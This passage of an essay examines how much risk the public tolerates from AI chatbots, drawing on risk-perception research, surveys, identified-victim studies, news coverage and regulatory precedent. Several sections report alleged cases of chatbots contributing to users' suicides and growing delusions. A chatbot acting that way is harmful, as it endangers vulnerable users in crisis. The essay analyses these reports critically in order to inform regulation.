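The engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer from people's behaviour how much risk they accept. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), he estimated the deaths per hour of exposure for activities such as hunting, skiing, smoking and the use of electricity, and compared them with the monetary value of the activities' benefits. He concluded that, for the same benefit, people accept about 1,000 times as much risk from an activity they choose as from one that others impose on them. He also thought that accepted risk rose with roughly the cube of the benefit, so people would accept about eight times the risk from an activity twice as beneficial.

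Starr assumed that society had already found a roughly acceptable balance by trial and error. This is doubtful for smoking, since many people took it up before they knew it could kill them, and just as doubtful for chatbots. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that about half of American adults use chatbots, and about a quarter use them daily. Starr's method would count this as evidence that Americans accept the risk, but they can hardly have accepted a risk that nobody has managed to estimate.

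His factor of 1,000 is also useless as a multiplier, because multiplying HSE's public limit by it would allow a chatbot to kill one in ten of its willing users every year. The direction of the effect is more credible than its size, and it suggests that people will tolerate more risk from a chatbot that adults choose to download than from one that schools require pupils to use.

### Dread and unfamiliarity

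In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues surveyed 76 members of the League of Women Voters in Eugene, Oregon, and their spouses about 30 activities and technologies, from mountain climbing to nuclear power. Some participants rated the benefits and others the risks, and everyone judged how safe each activity should be. They also rated the risks on nine characteristics, including whether people chose the risk, could control it, understood it and dreaded it.

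The participants thought that most of the activities were currently too dangerous, which contradicts Starr's assumption that society had found an acceptable balance. As he had described, they would tolerate more risk from voluntary activities. But they made similar allowances for risks that were familiar, controllable, well understood or immediate. Voluntary risks often have these features too, so Starr may have attributed to choice an effect that was partly due to the other features.

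In *Perception of Risk* (1987), Slovic reported a larger version of this research, with 81 hazards and 18 characteristics. Most of the characteristics clustered into two groups. *Dread* included a lack of control, fatal or catastrophic consequences, and an unfair distribution of risks and benefits. *Unknown risk* included being new, hard to observe, slow to take effect, and poorly understood by science. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it.

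Experts' risk ratings mostly followed annual deaths. In one comparison of 30 hazards, members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power as the riskiest and experts ranked it twentieth. Slovic thought the public was considering things that a count of deaths leaves out, such as what an accident might reveal about a technology, so he did not conclude that they were simply wrong. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 killed nobody directly, but it made people suspect that engineers understood nuclear reactors less well than they had claimed. A suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot could similarly alarm people who aren't afraid for themselves, if they take it as a sign that the company can't control its product.

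### Betrayal by a product meant to protect

People also react badly when something meant to keep them safe harms them. Koehler and Gershoff's *Betrayal Aversion* (2003) describes five studies of this reaction. In one kind of test, participants chose between two airbags. With the first, a driver in a serious crash had a 2 per cent chance of dying. With the second, the chance was 1 per cent, plus a 0.01 per cent chance that the airbag itself would kill the driver. Most people chose the first airbag, although it almost doubled their risk of death. When the extra 0.01 per cent risk didn't involve betrayal, most chose the safer option. Participants made similar choices about smoke alarms and vaccines.

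People face a similar choice with the chatbot that prevents 300 of 1,000 expected deaths but contributes to 100 others, so that 800 people die. Suppose a rival chatbot prevents only 100 deaths but contributes to none, so that 900 people die. Koehler and Gershoff's results suggest that many people would prefer the rival, even though 100 more people would die.

Betrayal should matter most for companion chatbots, because companies sell them as friends. Replika's maker has advertised it as "the AI companion who cares". People may judge a spreadsheet assistant less harshly for giving a despairing accountant a bad reply, because it was never sold to provide emotional support. ChatGPT is in between, since OpenAI markets it for general use but has also publicised its work with clinicians on how it responds to distress.

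### How much safer a machine must be

Studies of automated cars come closer than studies of airbags to measuring how much risk people tolerate. Claims Journal (2018) reports that Liu and colleagues asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk, with some groups considering automated cars and others considering human drivers. The researchers then compared the risk levels that equal shares of people accepted for each.

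"How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?" concluded that automated cars would be tolerable if they were four to five times as safe as human drivers, which would prevent 75 to 80 per cent of traffic deaths. To be broadly acceptable, they would have to be about a hundred times as safe as present traffic, which is roughly as safe as trains and airliners. By Waymo's own figures for serious crashes, its robotaxis meet the first standard but not the second.

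People may demand that self-driving cars be safer than the average driver partly because they overrate their own driving. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan argued in 2021 that most people think they drive better than average, so a car that is only as safe as the average driver seems to them less safe than driving themselves. The same overconfidence could make people more tolerant of chatbot risks in their own use. Someone who is sure that flattery would never fool him may see no danger in using a chatbot himself and still want strict rules for other people's children.

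### Which of these features chatbots have

| Feature that makes people less tolerant | How far chatbots have it |
|---|---|
| Others impose the risk | Little for adults who seek out a chatbot, more for children and for people who find one built into their phone |
| The person can't control the risk | Partly: anyone can close the app, but a user may not notice a delusion growing |
| People dread the harm | Strongly for a child's suicide, weakly for dependence |
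| The hazard is new or poorly understood | Strongly for the effects on mental health, although chatbots themselves are now familiar |
| Some people benefit while others bear the risk | Strongly, if most harm falls on people who were already ill |
| The product betrays trust | Strongly for companion chatbots, less for general-purpose ones |

Researchers do not seem to have run Slovic's tests on chatbots, so these entries are judgements. They imply that tolerance should depend on the user as much as on the product. A companion chatbot for teenagers has nearly every feature in the table, whereas few people would object to the risk an adult takes by using ChatGPT to plan meals.

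### What recent surveys measure

*Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 American adults in June 2026. For people who turn to chatbots because of loneliness, 39 per cent of respondents thought chatbots do more to hurt than help, and 19 per cent thought they do more to help. The figures were 36 and 17 per cent for depression, and 29 and 22 per cent for stress. About three in ten respondents were unsure in each case.

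Among respondents who said that chatbots mostly either hurt or help lonely people, 74 per cent of those aged 65 and over chose "hurt", compared with 68 per cent of those under 30. For depression, the gap was wider, at 80 and 64 per cent. Among all respondents, young adults were more likely than older people to choose "hurt" for loneliness, at 49 and 32 per cent, but older people were much more often unsure. Young adults use chatbots for emotional support more than older people do, so the results among those who chose a side fit the finding that familiarity makes people more tolerant, although the two generations differ in many other ways.

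YouGov's *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI exacerbating mental health problems* reports that 43 per cent of Americans were very concerned about this possibility, up from 35 per cent in June 2025. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 29 to 45 per cent. *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (Lange, 2026) describes a poll in which 73 per cent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society.

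None of these surveys measured how much risk people would tolerate. Someone can be very concerned about car crashes and still drive to work every day, and a person who thinks chatbots mostly hurt lonely people may still want adults to be free to use them. To measure tolerance, researchers have to ask people whether they would accept a given level of risk in exchange for a given benefit.

Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports that 94 per cent of 933 Australians surveyed expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Half would not accept even a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe in return for a solution to climate change and 20 more years of life. Both questions were about AI in general, and the second was about disasters larger than any companion chatbot could cause.

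The aviation standard also gives contradictory answers when applied to a chatbot, depending on whether risk is measured per use or per year, and the 94 per cent presumably had neither calculation in mind. Noetel puts aviation's risk at a 1 in 30 million chance of death per flight, or about 150 deaths a year. If each of the hypothetical chatbot's 240 billion conversations a year counts as a flight, the chatbot could cause 8,000 deaths a year and still be as safe as flying. If the limit is aviation's yearly total, the chatbot's 1,200 deaths a year are eight times the limit.

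Liu and colleagues' method would work better. Researchers could tell one group that a chatbot contributes to 1 death a year per million users, another group 1 per 100,000, and so on, and tell every group how many deaths it prevents. Other groups could be given the same figures for a crisis line or an antidepressant. The comparison would show whether people hold chatbots to a stricter standard and, if so, by what factor.

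### The identified victim

Public reaction may also depend on whether people know who was harmed. An *identified victim* is a known person, while a *statistical victim* is one of an expected number of victims. The economist Thomas Schelling described the difference in *The Life You Save May Be Your Own* (1968). He wrote that many people will send small donations if a six-year-old girl needs thousands of dollars for an operation that will keep her alive until Christmas, but few will grieve or donate if a lack of tax revenue lets hospitals decline and slightly more patients die. The death of a particular person inspires guilt and awe, he wrote, but "most of this awesomeness disappears when we deal with statistical death".

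A famous example is Jessica McClure, a toddler who fell down a well in Texas in 1987. Strangers sent her more than $700,000, which could have saved many children if spent on preventive health care. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, point out that several things influence donors in such cases, as the public knew Jessica's face and story, and also that she was one particular child.

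Researchers tested the effect of identifying a recipient, almost on its own, in two experiments. In a laboratory game, some participants lost their money and others could share theirs with one of the losers. People gave more if the experimenters had already drawn the recipient's number than if they were about to draw it, although the number told the givers nothing about the recipient. In the second experiment, people gave more to house a family that a charity had already chosen than one it had yet to choose.

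One explanation is that people respond to the share of a group that is in danger. The Decision Lab's *How priming affected donation amounts by 96%* gives the example of ten deaths, which are a disaster in a community of 200 but not in one of a million. A child trapped in a well who will die without help is a group of one, so the whole group is in danger. By the same reasoning, 1,200 deaths will seem trivial as a share of a chatbot's 1.2 billion users but terrible as a share of the few million who are in crisis.

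The best-known experiments on the effect are in *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006). Participants earned $5 for filling in a survey and could donate some of it to charity. Some read about Rokia, a hungry seven-year-old girl in Mali, some read statistics about hunger affecting millions of Africans, and some read both. According to The Decision Lab, those who read about Rokia gave an average of $2.38, those who read the statistics gave $1.14, and those who read both gave $1.43. Adding the statistics to Rokia's story therefore cut the average donation by 40 per cent.

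Small and colleagues also tried to correct the bias by telling people about it or encouraging them to think analytically. The gap in giving between the two kinds of victim shrank, but the British Psychological Society notes that this was because people gave less to the individual and no more to the many. That would discourage a regulator who hoped statistics would make people care equally about all of a chatbot's users.

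Later research has cast doubt on the effect. In 2016, Lee and Feeley combined 41 results from 22 experiments and found an average correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping. With a correlation of that size, a randomly chosen person who read about an identified victim would give more than one who read about statistical victims about 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect. In the largest experiment, which had 12,802 participants, the correlation was 0.004.

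Maier, Wong and Feldman then reanalysed the same experiments and found signs that journals had favoured positive results. After correcting for this, they estimated a correlation of 0.002, which is practically zero. They also tried to replicate the experiment with Rokia and found no effect. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a database of replications, lists no other attempt to replicate it. A replication with 1,835 Americans also failed to reproduce a related result from 2005, in which Kogut and Ritov found that people were readiest to help a single identified child.

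So it is no longer safe to say that people generally give more to a named victim. But the experiments measured small donations by people who had just read a short description, not whether a named victim makes people share an article, support a bill or join a campaign. California named a chatbot law after Adam Raine, but it might have passed the same law without his name on it.

### A transcript on one side and a number on the other

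Even if names have no effect on sympathy, they affect which cases people hear about. A user who dies after talking to a chatbot leaves a name, a family who can speak to reporters or sue, and sometimes a long transcript. Someone who would have died without a chatbot's help may not know it, or may not want to tell anyone. For example, the 30 Replika users who credited it with helping them avoid suicide are known only as a count in a journal article.

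Differences in who speaks publicly could greatly skew the news. If a chatbot prevents 300 deaths a year and contributes to 100, and a fifth of the bereaved families speak publicly but only 1 in 100 of the people saved does, readers will see 20 stories of harm and 3 of rescue. They would reasonably conclude that the chatbot kills far more people than it saves, although it prevents three times as many deaths as it contributes to.

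Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026), in *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, examined 71 news articles published between September 2025 and January 2026, covering 36 cases. They rated 41 per cent of the headlines as alarmist. Of the 61 articles with a clearly recorded outcome, 35 were about a suicide. The main evidence was chat logs or screenshots in 34 articles, and police or medical records in only one.

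Journalists usually hedged, most often writing that a chatbot had "allegedly" played a part, and only 5 of 61 articles stated that it had caused the harm. But just 4 of the 71 explicitly mentioned another possible explanation, such as an existing illness. Readers who see "allegedly" in an article that offers no other explanation will probably still blame the chatbot.

These figures mostly count articles, although Chung and colleagues sometimes describe them as cases. They report, for instance, that 90.5 per cent of minors had fatal outcomes, compared with 48.6 per cent of adults, but those are shares of articles. If ten newspapers each run one article about the same teenager's death, and nine other teenagers who recovered get one article each, more than half of the articles are about a death, but only one in ten of the teenagers died. The review therefore can't show that chatbots are deadlier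 for the young. It also can't show how often newspapers report that a chatbot helped someone, because the researchers searched only for reports of harm.

Lawsuits seem to determine which cases become known. Of the 45 articles with information about legal action, 42 mentioned a lawsuit. A legal complaint gives journalists a named victim, a company to blame and extracts from the conversations. If a man spends his savings on a delusion and is too embarrassed to sue, journalists have nothing to report, so the coverage probably underrepresents delusions relative to deaths.

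The coverage may itself do harm, because prominent reports of suicide can lead to further suicides. Reporting guidelines therefore advise journalists to avoid sensational language and to include a source of help. Three quarters of the articles included no such source, although these stories often criticise a chatbot for the same omission.

Large totals and named victims can be especially persuasive together. In UnHerd (2025), the writer Katherine Dee cites OpenAI's estimate that more than a million people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicide, describes two teenagers who died, and concludes that the risks are "intolerably large". She accepts that ChatGPT may lead some users to a hotline. But OpenAI's estimate counts people in distress, not people harmed, and the two deaths do not show what happened to the other users. Her argument that mass-market products should meet a safety baseline is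 reasonable, but this evidence does not measure how far ChatGPT falls short of one.

### Whether favouring identified victims is an error

If people do favour identified victims, they may have good reason to. Cohen, Daniels and Eyal collected arguments on both sides in *Identified versus Statistical Lives* (2015). One chapter, by the philosopher Johann Frick, considers the choice between treating people who already have HIV and preventing new infections. Doctors can name the patients who need treatment but not the people whom prevention will save.

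A chatbot company might face a similar choice. Suppose it can afford only one of two measures. The first would get urgent help to a user flagged by its software, who has a 50 per cent chance of dying without help and would certainly survive with it. The second would make a small change to the chatbot that lowers each of its 1.2 billion users' risk of dying by one in a billion. On average, the first measure would prevent 0.5 deaths and the second would prevent 1.2.

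The case for helping the flagged user is that the risk is concentrated on him. He stands to lose half his chance of living, while nobody else stands to lose more than a billionth. In *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), Frick defends comparing people's claims one at a time in this way, using each person's chances at the moment of decision. No other user could fairly tell the flagged man that her one-in-a-billion reduction in risk matters more than his life. Adding up all the tiny claims would let them outweigh his, but Rawls and Scanlon objected to aggregating across persons.

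The objection is that statistical victims are real people. If the company helps the flagged man, on average one or two users will die that year whom the other measure would have saved. Each will lose a whole life, not a billionth of one, and not knowing who they are doesn't seem to make their lives worth less. Frick accepts that comparing claims individually can lead to more deaths, and he treats such comparisons as only one part of morality, which concern for the total may sometimes outweigh.

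Comparing individuals also gives a different answer if people do it earlier. At the start of the year, before the software has flagged anyone, any user might turn out to be the person in crisis or one of the others. If they all had the same chances, each would prefer a rule of always choosing the second measure, because it gives everyone a better chance of surviving. A few months later, once the software has flagged the man in crisis, the same reasoning favours him, though it is hard to see why the timing should determine which measure is right.

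A chatbot company partly controls whether its victims are identified, because a user in crisis is identified only if the company runs software to detect them. If the law demanded much more for identified people than for unidentified people at statistical risk, a company could reduce its duties by switching the software off. A regulator should therefore hold the company to the same duties toward users it could easily have identified as toward those it did identify.

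Daniels has argued that reasonable people will keep disagreeing about how much concentrated risk matters, so officials should settle such choices through a fair and public process. That seems right for close cases like this one, which weighs 1.2 deaths against half a death. If the second measure would save 50 people, the flagged man's claim looks much weaker, though it would still be painful to refuse him.

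But these arguments for priority concern people who can still be saved, so they don't apply in the same way to the people in the newspapers, most of whom are dead. When a legislature votes on a law named after a dead teenager, the children the law would protect are statistical victims. His family may have a strong claim to an explanation and compensation, but that is no reason to design the law around the way he died if another failure endangers more children.

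### Whether to follow, correct or ignore the public

After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, Britain began to require licences for companies that sold caving, climbing and water sports to young people. The historic risk of death from such activities was low, and the government normally reserved licensing for dangerous work such as making explosives, running nuclear installations or handling asbestos. But when HSE's governing commission consulted the public, people wanted licensing anyway, and the requirement took effect in 1996. HSE said the public expected organisations that offer young people adventure to take very great care of them. Parents could expect the same of companies that offer their children AI companionship.

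HSE also warned against regulating "slavishly" under pressure from graphic images, because the concern may prove temporary and the resulting rule costly. Stephen Breyer, later a US Supreme Court justice, made a stronger version of this argument in *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993). He thought public alarm and hasty laws led American agencies to spend enormous sums on tiny risks while neglecting bigger ones. He wanted a small group of expert officials, shielded from political pressure, to set priorities.

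In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) makes a similar argument about the nearly 100 chatbot safety bills that American states had introduced by August. Ambrose sees in them a familiar reflex to protect children from every new technology, and fears a patchwork of rules that burdens companies without making children safer. Ambrose favours parental controls, transparency and safeguards against documented harms. By contrast, Americans for Responsible Innovation begins its case for a duty of care with claims that Character.AI contributed to several teenagers' suicides.

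Ambrose is right that alarm doesn't make a bill effective. A ban on chatbots for under-18s could send a lonely teenager to a less careful product. But calling the alarm a moral panic doesn't show that it is mistaken, and waiting for documented harms would favour companies that withhold their data. HSE associated children's vulnerability with societal concern long before chatbots existed.

A regulator can separate the public's factual beliefs from its moral judgements. The belief that chatbots cause most teenage suicides is factual, and the regulator should correct it if it is false. But death rates cannot refute the moral judgement that a company should not profit from a lonely child's attention without testing how its product responds to despair. The public's anger at landlords was also a moral judgement, and HSE was right to act on it even though gas was killing very few people.

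The distinction also helps in cases of betrayal. People who prefer the more dangerous airbag may not realise how much risk they are adding, and a regulator could tell them. If they still prefer it, they may reasonably care about how they die as well as their chance of dying. The regulator could let adults choose for themselves, but it would need a stronger reason to make everyone use the chatbot with the higher death rate.

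Correcting false beliefs is hard. HSE observed that even excellent risk assessments often fail to reassure people, because those who reject an assessment's assumptions will also reject its result. Shell's plan to sink the Brent Spar oil platform in the Atlantic caused a public controversy of this kind. Chatbot companies are poorly placed to correct false beliefs. They hold most of the data, and in Noetel's survey only 23 per cent of Australians trusted technology companies to ensure that AI was safe. An independent body would have to publish the figures, including how many people chatbots appear to help.

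Ignoring the public would be worse, even where the regulator is sure of its numbers. People who lose trust in a regulator may stop believing its reassurances about other products, and legislators may overrule it with a cruder law. HSE instead accounted for public feeling in its calculations by putting a higher value on preventing deaths that people are especially averse to. In the human review example, the programme cost £468 million a year and produced £240 million of benefit. If a regulator doubled the value of each prevented death because people particularly dread such deaths, the benefit would be £480 million, and even an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would favour the programme. The regulator would have to justify the doubling with evidence about what people value, so that the loudest newspaper campaign doesn't determine the figure.

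Such evidence hardly exists, partly because few people have looked for it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer a score of zero for consultation because it found no sign that the developer had asked the public what level of risk was acceptable. A regulator could ask the public itself. It could bring together a few hundred people, including bereaved relatives and users who say that a chatbot saved them, give them the risk estimates and their uncertainties, and let them question experts before they answer. It should show them each risk per conversation, per person in crisis and as a yearly total, because people who would tolerate the risk per conversation might well reject the yearly total.
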